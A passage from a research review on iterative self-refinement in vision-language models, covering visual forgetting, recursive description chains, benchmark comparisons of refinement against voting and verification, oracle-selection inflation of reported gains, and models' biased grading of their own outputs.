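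Suppose all attention weights were equal, the image had 600 tokens, the question had 50, and each answer had 250. The image would receive 92% of the attention at the start of round 1. At the start of round 6, it would receive 67% if the loop passed on only the latest answer, and 32% if it passed on all five. Real attention is far from equal, but a loop that keeps the whole history does divide attention among more tokens in every round.

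Measurements of real models show the same trend. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens of an answer and then fell steadily on all four benchmarks, while attention to the model's own text grew until it dominated. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that attention to the image had largely faded after about 20% of the tokens. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also found that text dominates, but that models still focus accurately on the relevant parts of the image when their attention returns to it.

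A drop in attention to the image can be harmless, because once a model has correctly written that the card reads 2.70, it can work from that sentence. But if it has misread the number as 2.10, it most needs to check the photograph at the point when it is paying the least attention to it. *Remember-R1* (2026) defines visual forgetting as the drop in image attention between the early and late parts of an answer, and cautions that attention does not fully describe a model's behavior.

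Intervention experiments provide stronger evidence. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) put the image back into the context at regular intervals during the reasoning, or inserted sentences such as "I have to look back". With either change, attention to the image jumped immediately and the models reasoned better.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, built pairs of images with a small difference that changes the correct answer to the same question. They counted how often a model that solved at least one image of a pair gave the same answer for both. Even capable models among the 24 tested sometimes failed to change their answer, and some failed more often when the edited image followed an earlier answer. This last setting resembles a refinement loop, because the model's input contains both an earlier answer and an image that contradicts it.

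None of these studies measured how attention changes from one round of refinement to the next. Attention to the image may peak again at the start of each round, because the model begins a new answer. From round 2 on, though, the context also contains an interpretation of the image, and the instruction asks the model to work on that text.

### When the source leaves the loop

In some chains, the original is available only at the first step. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o describe a photograph and the image generator DALL-E 3 draw a new picture from the description. GPT-4o then described the new picture, and so on up to generation 39. Each of the 60 starting photographs showed a person, an elephant, a toilet, a train, an apple or a fire hydrant.

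| Generation | Pictures that still contain the original kind of object |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 68.3% |
| 20 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 48.3% |
| 39 | 40.0% |

One chain began with a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. The child was gone by generation 5, and by generation 19 the picture showed robed figures under a glowing mandala among planets. The chains also did not converge. In 95% of them, the pictures stayed similar for at least five generations in a row, but most then changed to something else.

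Text passed repeatedly through a model loses facts in a similar way. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. After each pass, a judge model split the text into individual claims and checked them against the original. Llama-3.1-8B lost facts slowly when translating through French and several times faster through Thai.

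In a Thai chain, the original news item said that a lorry driver had paid a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth pass, the text said that a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, it said that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number stayed the same through all 100 passes, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. In chains that mixed two languages and two models, the share of claims supported by the original had fallen to 6% after ten passes.

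Temperature made a large difference. In chains through French, near temperature 0, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two passes and then stayed level, but at temperature 1.0 it kept falling. The result near temperature 0 is a real example of the halving-rate case in the arithmetic. A stricter prompt, which forbade adding, omitting or changing details, also slowed the loss.

These chains differ from a refinement loop in two ways. They start from a correct text or a real photograph, so the content can only get worse, whereas the first answer in a refinement loop may be wrong and may improve. They also give the model no original to check against. Once the child has vanished from the picture, the model can restore him only by chance, so both $b$ and $b/(a+b)$ are close to zero. In a loop that shows the photograph in every round, the model can reread the price card, so $b$ can stay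 well above zero. Its value depends on how much the model uses the photograph, and a model that works mainly from its own last answer behaves partly like one of these chains.

*RICO* (2025) suggests that losing access to the original image harms accuracy more than repeatedly converting between captions and pictures. Its method turns a caption into a picture, compares that picture with the original, and corrects the caption where they differ. The captions improved with each pass, mostly in the first two.

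### When only the wording changes

The questioning studies scored answers against a correct option, so the drops they measured are losses of accuracy. A falling similarity score is harder to interpret. Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning. Similarity of wording fell fast, while the share of facts preserved fell more steadily and was still falling at the end. The similarity score alone would have overstated the early loss of facts, and a leveling-off in the score would have hidden the later loss.

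Similarity can also stay high while the main fact is lost. In the chains that Conde and colleagues ran, the toilet pictures were the most stable of the six categories by every similarity measure they compared. Yet only 51% of the pictures in these chains contained a toilet, because the generator often drew a bathroom without one. Descriptions 39 generations apart had an average similarity of 0.88 on a BERT-based measure, but descriptions of two entirely different pictures, a bathroom and a science-fiction scene, scored 0.86.

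How quickly accuracy falls is weak evidence of the cause. A message that casts doubt on the answer causes most of the drop at once, as when GPT-3.5 fell from 70% to 45%, whereas accumulating additions and the image's fading influence would lower accuracy over several rounds. Jin and colleagues describe a gradual fall in the six-round experiment, which fits these slower causes better, but it fits a gradual change of wording equally well.

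## Tests of self-refinement on visual tasks

On visual benchmarks with known answers, self-refinement has raised the accuracy of some commercial models by about ten points, but it has done little for open models or made them worse. Some of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in their models, prompts and baselines.

### Commercial and open models on reasoning problems

Ahmadpour and colleagues tested six models on two visual reasoning benchmarks. MathVista contains mathematical problems set in visual contexts, and MMMU contains university-level questions from six disciplines. Their loop allowed up to three critiques and rewrites. For comparison, the models also answered in a single pass, with an instruction to reason step by step, and by majority vote over five answers.

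| Benchmark and model | Single pass | Step by step | Self-refinement | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.1% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o mini | 64.5% | 65.9% | 73.0% | 68.3% |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL (open) | 68.3% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 79.6% |
| MathVista, Mulberry (open) | 59.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% | 70.6% |
| MathVista, InternVL2.5 (open) | 63.0% | 63.0% | 60.2% | 73.5% |
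| MMMU, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.0% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| MMMU, Claude 3 Haiku | 32.4% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL (open) | 36.7% | 38.1% | 37.6% | 45.2% |
| MMMU, Mulberry (open) | 28.6% | 39.0% | 38.1% | 40.5% |
| MMMU, InternVL2.5 (open) | 39.5% | 45.2% | 40.0% | 42.9% |

All the MathVista percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 211, a small part of the benchmark's 6,141. On that count, Gemini answered 20 more questions correctly after refinement and GPT-4o mini 18 more, while Qwen answered one fewer, Mulberry four fewer and InternVL six fewer. Chance is unlikely to explain the two gains but could easily explain the three losses. The open models' results are therefore good evidence that refinement did not help them, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

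With voting, the same open models answered 22 to 24 more questions correctly. They could evidently produce the right answer often enough for a vote to find it, but the critique did not lead them to it. Lack of computing time doesn't explain this, since the loop made seven calls to the model (a first answer, three critiques and three rewrites), compared with five for the vote.

On MMMU, the measured benefit of refinement depends on the baseline. Refinement improved all five models' scores over a single pass, with Mulberry gaining 9.5 points. But all three open models scored higher when told to reason step by step than with refinement, though Mulberry only slightly. The step-by-step instruction is probably the fairer baseline, because a critique also lets the model reason in words. Gemini and Claude still scored 6.2 points higher with refinement than with that instruction.

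Ahmadpour and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score five answers from each model and kept the highest-scoring one. This raised Qwen from 36.7% to 47.1% on MMMU. For all three open models, it scored 1.4 to 4.7 points higher than choosing the answer to which the model itself gave the highest probability. They conclude that external verification gives open models the most reliable gains, but voting did better for Mulberry, and step-by-step reasoning did better for both Mulberry and InternVL. The verifier was also far stronger on these questions than the models it judged, so it brought in knowledge that they lacked. When Gemini verified its own answers, the result was 67.6%, the same as with self-refinement.

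### Questions about what is in the picture

MathVista and MMMU mix errors of perception, such as misreading a price card, with errors of reasoning, so Ahmadpour and colleagues added MMBench, which mostly tests recognition. Across its 20 categories, voting raised Qwen from 132 to 140 correct answers out of 162, and Gemini from 128 to 139. They report no self-refinement scores on MMBench, but say it can do slightly better than the other methods in a few categories. They suggest, without testing this, that refinement lets a model look at the image again, whereas voting repeats the same misperception.

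Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, ran an experiment that comes closer to testing it. The model had to name the object in a given region of a crowded scene, using 100 images from each of two datasets, ADE20k and COCO. Three loops started from the same first answers:

- In self-correction, the model received the instruction to review and refine its answer carefully, three times in a row.
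- In binary verification, a second call to the same model looked at a crop or a marked copy of the image and judged whether the proposed name fit the object. If it did not, the model tried again.
- In noise-free feedback, software compared the answer with the reference answer and told the model whether it was right, without revealing the correct name.

| Dataset and model | First answer | Self-correction | Binary verification | Noise-free feedback |
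|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20k, LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 53.2% |
| ADE20k, ViP-LLaVA | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| ADE20k, CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.6% | 22.1% |
| ADE20k, GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% |
| COCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 36.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| COCO, ViP-LLaVA | 37.3% | 31.1% | 40.4% | 52.5% |
| COCO, CogVLM | 14.8% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 21.3% |
| COCO, GPT-4V | 40.9% | 32.8% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

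The last two columns show accuracy after five corrections, or after three for GPT-4V. Self-correction lowered accuracy in seven of the eight cases. GPT-4V, the only commercial model of the four, lost 18 points on ADE20k with its first revision and changed little afterwards. GPT-3.5's accuracy followed the same pattern when it was asked "Are you sure?"

Binary verification helped in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 4.5 points, although the verdicts came from the same model. The crop showed only the region that the question already specified, so it contained no hint about the answer. The gains support the idea that a second look can help if the loop provides one. However, verification differed from self-correction in both the altered image and the yes/no question, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Binary verification was also better at spotting errors. For LLaVA, its F1 score on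 this task was 0.62, compared with 0.51 for self-correction.

Even with perfect verdicts, the models still got about half or more of the answers wrong. Assuming LLaVA kept all its right answers on ADE20k, it corrected only about 15% of its wrong ones after the first verdict. When Liao and colleagues gave the models the correct name outright, LLaVA scored 94.8%, CogVLM 77.0% and ViP-LLaVA 75.0%. The scoring may account for part of the shortfall, since it matched each free-text reply to the closest label in a list that includes similar labels such as "grass" and "field".

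*Self-Correction is More than Refinement* tried to get models to re-examine images by changing only the instruction. Three open models answered between 500 and 765 multiple-choice questions from each of six benchmarks, then revised their answers once. One prompt asked the model to find problems in its answer. The other three asked, respectively, whether it had missed details in the image, understood the context, or misread any part of the scene. Accuracy rose in only 2 of the 72 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, by 3.0 and 0.6 points.

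Most of the other changes were losses too large to be due to chance. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs, MiniCPM fell from 61.7% to 48.5% even with the prompt that worked best there, and to 42.6% after two more revisions. Some of the lowest scores probably include replies in the wrong format. On one benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 36% to 12% with the prompt about context. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its replies may no longer have named an option.

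Some of the successes were also flawed. In one example, a model correctly changed its count of chairs from two to three but got their colors wrong.

### Finding an error and repairing it

A correction can fail because the model misses the error or because it notices the error but cannot fix it, and a change in accuracy does not distinguish the two. *MMRefine* (Paik, Kim and Im, 2025) tested detection and correction separately. It used 800 solutions that four models wrote for 200 mathematics problems, half of which included images. Seventeen models reviewed the solutions step by step and tried to correct any error they found. If a solution was wrong, the reviewer could miss the error, detect it without correcting it, correct it without reaching a right solution, or correct it and complete a right solution. If a solution was right, the reviewer could confirm it or raise a false alarm.

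| Reviewer | Detects the error | Corrects the error | Completes a right solution | False alarm on a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 43.2% | 29.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.3% | 64.5% | 45.2% | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.1% | 32.7% | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B (open) | 68.9% | 21.8% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| InternVL2.5-78B (open) | 84.4% | 32.7% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
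| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (open) | 77.9% | 16.1% | 10.5% | 33.0% |

Every model in the table detected most errors but fully repaired fewer than half of the wrong solutions. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, served as the judge and agreed with human verdicts only 72% of the time.

Paik and colleagues score each model by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its rate of complete repairs. Only 4 of the 14 open models score above zero. GPT-4o (22.5) and Gemini (23.1) have nearly equal scores but would not benefit equally from refinement. If we use the false-alarm rate as $a$ and the rate of complete repairs as $b$, revision lowers accuracy when initial accuracy is above the break-even level $b/(a+b)$, which is 81% for GPT-4o, 74% for Claude, 67% for Gemini and 24% for Llama.

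Paik and colleagues also had these four models review their own answers to MathVista questions. GPT-4o's score rose 0.7 points from 60.5%, and Claude's rose 0.2 from 63.0%. Gemini's fell 1.0 from 71.6%, and Llama's fell 1.1 from 48.4%. All four scores moved in the direction that the break-even level predicts.

The agreement is weak evidence at best. The MMRefine rates come from a different set of problems, a false alarm doesn't always change the final answer, and changes of about one point in a single run are close to noise. On a benchmark of text problems, the same calculation wrongly predicts a loss for Gemini.

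Models in MMRefine also mostly reviewed solutions written by another model, which makes the task easier for strong reviewers. GPT-4o's summary score was 33.4 on Llama's solutions and 21.0 on its own, while Claude's was 18.5 on Llama's and 3.7 on its own. Paik and colleagues suspect that Llama's mistakes tend to be on easier problems, where a stronger model can readily fix them.

Annotators also sorted the wrong solutions by the type of their first error. The six types were misunderstanding the problem, faulty logic, miscalculation, faulty algebra, misperceiving the image and faulty spatial reasoning.

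| First error | Wrong solutions | GPT-4o repairs | Gemini 1.5 Pro repairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 60 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Logic | 177 | 29.4% | 48.6% | 22.0% |
| Calculation | 61 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 18.0% |
| Algebra | 49 | 34.7% | 61.2% | 28.6% |
| Visual perception | 160 | 26.3% | 35.0% | 13.8% |
| Spatial reasoning | 26 | 11.5% | 23.1% | 0.0% |

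The commercial models repaired the two image-related error types least often. Paik and colleagues found that small models often handle image-related errors comparatively well, and Qwen2-VL-7B repaired 34.6% of the spatial errors, more than any commercial model. But only 26 solutions had spatial errors, so its lead over Gemini was three solutions.

### Models trained to refine

The models in these tests had no special training for the refinement loop. Three studies added such training, and in each, the training used information from outside the model.

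*Self-Correction is More than Refinement* trained models on their own attempts at revision. The models answered questions from a pool of 26,981 and then revised their answers. Whenever exactly one of the two answers was right, the pair became a training example, and the training raised the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. MiniCPM produced 1,853 such pairs, and after training, its first answers improved on all eight test benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Training on the right answers alone gave part of this gain. The benchmarks' answer keys determined which answer in each pair was right, although the paper describes the method as free of external feedback. The training is also meant to make later rounds unnecessary, so the gain is in the first answer and doesn't show whether the model became better at revising.

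*From Stages to States* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained models specifically for iterative self-refinement, using a method called ReState. The model receives a question and a chain of reasoning that may be empty, sound or flawed, and learns to produce sound reasoning and the right answer in every case. Its own recent attempts are also used as inputs, so it sees during training the kind of text it will be given in later rounds. Supervision came from reference answers and reasoning chains prepared in advance. For the study's 10,000-question dataset, VersaCoT-10K, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chains and Gemini 3.5 Flash screened them.

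The three trained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, improved with refinement on all three benchmarks in the test.

| Benchmark | Gain after one revision, in points | Highest gain in nine rounds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| VersaCoT-10K | 1.10–2.65 | 1.95–3.45 |
| ScienceQA | 0.04–0.54 | 0.09–0.54 |
| M³CoT | 1.99–3.62 | 2.16–4.91 |

The larger figures depend on oracle selection. Yu and colleagues report the highest test accuracy in any of the nine rounds, which can be identified only with the reference answers. The gains after a single revision do not depend on this selection. On VersaCoT-10K, later rounds added at most 0.85 points to those gains, or 17 of 2,000 test questions, and some of that comes from choosing the best round. It may matter more that accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fluctuated slightly, whereas MiniCPM without such training lost 19 points on RealWorldQA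 in three revisions.

ReState training transfers only partly to other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.8% on M³CoT without training, 85.0% after training on that benchmark's own training questions, and 61.2% after training on VersaCoT-10K. The other two models gained 0.7 and 2.3 points on M³CoT after training on VersaCoT-10K. On ScienceQA, two of the three models gained less than a point and the third lost half a point. Most of the improvement on M³CoT therefore came from training on similar questions.

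Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Reflection*, trained models to refine descriptions of images. They had a model write eight captions for each of 10,000 images at different temperatures. Another vision-language model scored the captions, as did rules that checked objects, attributes and relations against the image. The captions for each image then formed a conversation, ordered from worst to best, with feedback after each caption. Training penalized the low-scoring captions and rewarded the high-scoring ones.

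At inference, a critic model scores each new description and gives reasons, and the describing model sees the whole exchange in the next round. By the definition used here, this is external feedback, not self-refinement. Wei and colleagues also measured attention between rounds, which the studies of visual forgetting had not done. Across 1,000 cases, the average activation of the image tokens rose over five rounds. Repeated refinement therefore does not necessarily reduce a model's attention to the image, although here both the training and the critic's comments directed the model back to it.

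### What might explain the split

Ahmadpour and colleagues' results only loosely support their suggestion that stronger models are better at criticizing their own work. Before refinement, GPT-4o mini scored below Qwen on MathVista, and Claude 3 Haiku scored below both Qwen and InternVL on MMMU. Yet both commercial models improved with refinement, while the open models did no better with it than with step-by-step reasoning. Initial accuracy evidently does not explain this difference. The commercial models may have had more training in reviewing and revising text, but this is conjecture, because their developers do not publish such details.

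MMRefine allows a rough comparison by model size because it tests several models from the same family. The share of wrong solutions that InternVL2.5 fully repaired rose from 1.9% for the 1-billion-parameter version to 20.3% for the 78-billion version. False alarms did not fall steadily with size, and the largest version raised them on 18.0% of correct solutions, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion version. In the Qwen2-VL family, the 7-billion-parameter model repaired more than the 72-billion one. Size seems to help with repairs in some families, but not to make a model safer to run in a loop.

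Better evidence for a difference between reasoning and perception comes from MMRefine, in which the same models reviewed solutions to text and visual problems under the same instructions. GPT-4o's summary score was 33.8 on text and 12.9 on images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 45.1 and −8.8. The two sets of problems came from different sources, so they may also differ in difficulty. Gemini also repaired about two thirds of the calculation errors but about one third of the perception errors, which supports the same distinction.

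This could explain why GPT-4V lost accuracy when naming objects while later commercial models gained accuracy on MathVista. But the experiments also used different instructions. Ahmadpour and colleagues asked for a critique and let the model decide that nothing needed to change, which makes it somewhat less likely to abandon a right answer. Liao and colleagues asked only for a review and a refined answer. Running both instructions on the same models and images could show whether the task or the wording mattered more.

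Differences in wording, starting point or sample may also explain the conflicting MathVista results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 9.5 points in one study, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 1.0 in another. Paik and colleagues started from step-by-step answers and allowed one review. Measured from step-by-step answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain falls to 4.7 points, or ten questions.

The tests on images show no simple effect of difficulty, although easy questions leave more right answers that refinement can turn wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained more on MathVista, where it started at 80%, than on MMMU, where it started at 61%. With the prompt to find problems, MiniCPM lost about ten points on both MMBench, where it started at 79%, and MMStar, where it started at 50%.

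Special training is the explanation that has been tested most directly. Yu and colleagues removed one kind of training input at a time. Without the model's own earlier attempts, final accuracy on VersaCoT-10K fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, and without the flawed reasoning chains it fell by 0.2 to 0.6. Training a model on its own attempts therefore helps it during self-refinement, at least on questions similar to those in its training data.

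None of these comparisons included a refinement loop with the strongest models of 2026. Yu and colleagues tested some of that year's models in a single pass, and the scores indicate how much refinement could improve them. On ScienceQA, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all scored about 98%. If a revision repaired 30% of their wrong answers, as GPT-4o's reviews did in MMRefine, it would still lower accuracy if it spoiled more than about 0.6% of the right ones. On M³CoT, where the same three models scored between 77% and 81%, that limit would be between 7% and 9%.

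## Whether a model can pick its best attempt

Refinement that turns some right answers into wrong ones could still be useful if the model kept the better attempt each time. If it correctly gives the price of the pears as 2.70 in round 1 but changes it to 2.10 in round 2, it would need to recognize that the first answer was better and return it. Several reported gains from refinement depended on researchers using the reference answers to choose which attempt counted.

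### Scores that use the answer key

Oracle selection uses the reference to pick the highest-scoring answer in a series. If $s(y_t)$ is the score of the answer in round $t$, the oracle score for a question is $\max_t s(y_t)$, which is never lower than $s(y_1)$. An oracle score therefore cannot show that refinement makes answers worse, even if the later rounds are random guesses.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this problem behind earlier claims that language models can correct their own reasoning. They ran two versions of the loop on text questions, with at most two revisions. In one, software compared each answer with the key and stopped the loop once the answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

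| Model and benchmark | First answer | Key decides when to stop | No key, two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

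The gains in the third column require little skill. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Suppose a program guesses at random whenever the answer key marks an answer as wrong, and never repeats an option. It would correct a quarter of the wrong answers on the first retry and a third of the rest on the second, or half in total. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, it would reach 87.9%, almost as high as GPT-3.5's own score in that column. Starting from GPT-4's 82.0%, it would reach 91.0% and beat GPT-4, which tended to keep its first answers.

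Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, saw the same split over a longer series of revisions. GPT-3.5 revised its answers to two sets of school mathematics problems, either alone or with CRITIC, which gives the model feedback from tools such as a code executor. When they counted only changes from wrong to right, accuracy rose steadily with each round. When they counted every change, accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell by two or three points. They also report that CRITIC's published gains came from using labels to revise only the wrong answers, so a method that uses tool feedback may still have been scored with access to the correct answers.

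Their own method selects an answer without using labels. After each revision, a model acting as instructor compares the old and new answers. If they differ, it keeps the one it judges better. If they agree, it judges whether they solve the problem, then either stops the loop or triggers a new attempt. The method improved results by 10.1% on average over established methods in mathematics and commonsense reasoning. The instructor also receives a general principle for solving each problem, which a model writes after seeing human-written examples, so part of the gain may come from these hints.

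### Three attempts at a box

*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, by Tripathy and Krishnan, measures the effect of oracle selection on images. This is the red-box loop, in which a model predicts a box, sees it drawn on the image and corrects it twice. The model receives a phrase such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left" and has to locate what it describes. The score for a box $A$ against the reference box $B$ is their overlap, known as intersection over union:

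$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by at least one}}.$$

If one 100-by-100-pixel box lies 20 pixels to the right of another, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, the overlap drops to 5,000/15,000, or 0.33. A box counts as right if its overlap with the reference is at least 0.5.

Tripathy and Krishnan used Qwen3-VL-4B, which got 79.6% of 505 test images right with a single answer. They trained it for the refinement loop in two stages. In the supervised stage, it learned from sequences that moved in steps from one of its own faulty boxes to the correct one, with explanations by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward based mainly on how well the last box overlapped the correct one. They then applied several rules for choosing one of the three boxes.

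| Rule | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first box | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Take the last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop when successive boxes overlap by at least 0.9 | 64.4% | 75.6% |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Take the box with the highest self-rated confidence | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Take the best box according to the reference | 82.0% | 82.0% |

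Only the last rule beats a single answer, by 2.4 points (12 images), and no deployed system could use it. An earlier version of the paper had the same method and boxes but reported only these best-box scores, and it concluded that iterating works.

Stopping when the box settles did poorly because the first box was usually good. The first box had an overlap of at least 0.75 on 66% of the images, and after supervised training the later boxes were worse on 63% of those images and better on only 9%. On about 20% of the images, the first box had an overlap below 0.5. There the oracle raised the average overlap from 0.10 to 0.20, but most of the boxes it chose were still failures. Reinforcement learning reduced the harm from refinement, largely because the model learned not to change its box.

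Without training for the loop, the model's last box was right on only 17.0% of the images. Much of this drop came from formatting errors. The last readable box was right on 48.7%, so on almost a third of the images the model gave a correct box and then wrote something the software could not parse. The paper also gives 48.7% as the untrained model's best-of-three score, which is odd because the best of three boxes cannot score below the first. Perhaps the first box inside the loop was already much worse than an ordinary single answer, for example because the prompt was different.

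### What self-rated confidence is worth

Tripathy and Krishnan measured confidence by drawing each box on the image, asking the trained model whether it was correct, and recording the probability of "yes". This probability had a correlation of 0.23 with the true overlap after supervised training and 0.22 after reinforcement learning, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overlap. The average probability of "yes" was about 0.40, although most boxes were right.

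*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a way to translate such a correlation into a gain. If a judge's scores have correlation $\rho$ with true quality, picking the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts yields on average

$$\rho \times E[\max\nolimits_N]$$

standard deviations of quality above a random pick, where $E[\max_N]$ is what a perfect judge would gain. In its simulations, a judge with $\rho = 0.5$ achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. For three attempts, a perfect judge gains about 0.85 standard deviations, and one with $\rho = 0.22$ gains about 0.19.

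This calculation assumes that the attempts are equally good on average. In the box loop, the first attempt is better on average than the others, so a weak judge can do worse than always taking the first. After reinforcement learning, taking the box with the highest confidence picked the best one on 84.6% of the images, while always taking the first box would have picked it on 90%.

The probabilities a model gives to a box's coordinates are also a poor guide to whether the box is around the right object. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six models using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong box looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the average coordinate probability gave 0.61 to 0.67. Asking the model again doesn't solve the problem either. For four Qwen models, 21 to 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place under seven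 altered views of the image, so a rule based on agreement would accept them.

The models' internal states contain more information about errors. Cui and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the box from a model's internal state just before it writes the coordinates. A large gap between the predicted and written boxes suggests that the written one surrounds the wrong object. They combined this signal with another, and neither needs correct boxes for training. If a person reviewed the most suspicious fifth of the answers, the combination would catch 61% of the wrong-object errors, compared with 31% for the coordinate probabilities and 20% for random selection. The combination flagged about half of all errors, hardly more than the other signal did alone. The method needs access to the model's internals and has so far shown gains on only one family of test images. It also doesn't supply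 a better box when it flags a bad one.

### The correct box drawn on the image

A model that cannot judge its own box might still use a good hint. Tripathy and Krishnan tested this by changing the box in the picture before one refinement step while keeping the text of the first answer the same. They drew the model's own box, the reference box, or a wrong box made by mirroring the reference box through the center of the image.

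| Box on the image | Overlap with the reference, supervised | Overlap with the reference, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The correct one | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| The mirrored one | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Drawing the correct box hardly helped. The model corrected 14 to 18% of the first boxes that had missed when it saw the correct box, compared with 11 to 13% when it saw its own box again. The mirrored box made the model's answers worse, even though the model did not move toward it. Tripathy and Krishnan conclude that the loop responds to the presence of a drawn box, not its position.

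The setup may explain this result. The context still contained the coordinates of the first answer, which contradicted the correct box in the picture. The instruction also told the model to find and correct errors in the red box, so a model that followed it would have moved away from a correct box. A prompt that allowed the model to accept the box might produce a different result. Still, the experiment shows that this loop, as built and trained, gets almost no new information from the picture of the box, which was supposed to provide it.

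### A protocol for reporting gains

Tripathy and Krishnan propose that every study of iterative box-drawing report three accuracies: for the first answer, for the best rule that works without labels, and for the oracle. Let $m_{\text{first}}$ be the accuracy of the first answer, $m_\pi$ the accuracy under a label-free rule $\pi$, and $m_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of the best attempt per image. Two differences follow:

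$$\Delta = m_{\text{oracle}} - \max_{\pi} m_\pi, \qquad g = \max_{\pi \neq \text{first}} m_\pi - m_{\text{first}}.$$

The gap $\Delta$ is the part of the oracle score that none of the tested rules can reach. The gain $g$ is what a user gets from iterating, which is worthwhile only if $g$ is positive. In this study $\Delta$ was 2.4 points after supervised training and 2.6 after reinforcement learning, so the whole advertised gain was out of reach. Tripathy and Krishnan report $g$ as −11.1 and −3.8 points, but those figures leave out the best rule, which uses self-rated confidence. Including it raises $g$ to −7.3 and −3.2, still negative.

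A small $\Delta$ does not by itself indicate quality, because a model that always returns its first answer unchanged has $\Delta = 0$. Taking the maximum over rules is also a mild form of selection, since a researcher who tries twenty rules on the same test images may find one that beats the first answer by luck. The protocol therefore uses a list of rules fixed in advance, and choosing the rule on separate validation images would be safer still.

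The study covers only one small model family, 2,400 training examples, two corrections per image and one object per phrase. Its confidence ratings came from one prompt, and the model rated its own boxes. Tripathy and Krishnan suggest that a separately trained verifier might do better. Liao and colleagues tested models on naming the object in a marked region. In those tests, even yes/no verdicts from the same model, based on a crop or marked image, raised accuracy a little, mostly in the first round. Checking a name against a crop may be easier than checking whether a box fits a phrase.

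### Models that grade their own text

For descriptions and other free text, the usual way to pick an attempt is to let the model score them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far such scores stray over ten refinements. Their measure of self-bias is the average difference between the model's score $\hat\theta_i$ for its output and the true quality $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right).$$

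Translations from Yoruba to English were scored from −25 to 0, with points deducted for each error. One annotator rated 50 translations per model before and after ten refinements. GPT-4's bias toward its own translations grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve. In one case, the source text described mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that healthy rats had developed diabetes. Over two refinements, it polished the wording but kept the reversed meaning. GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 both times.

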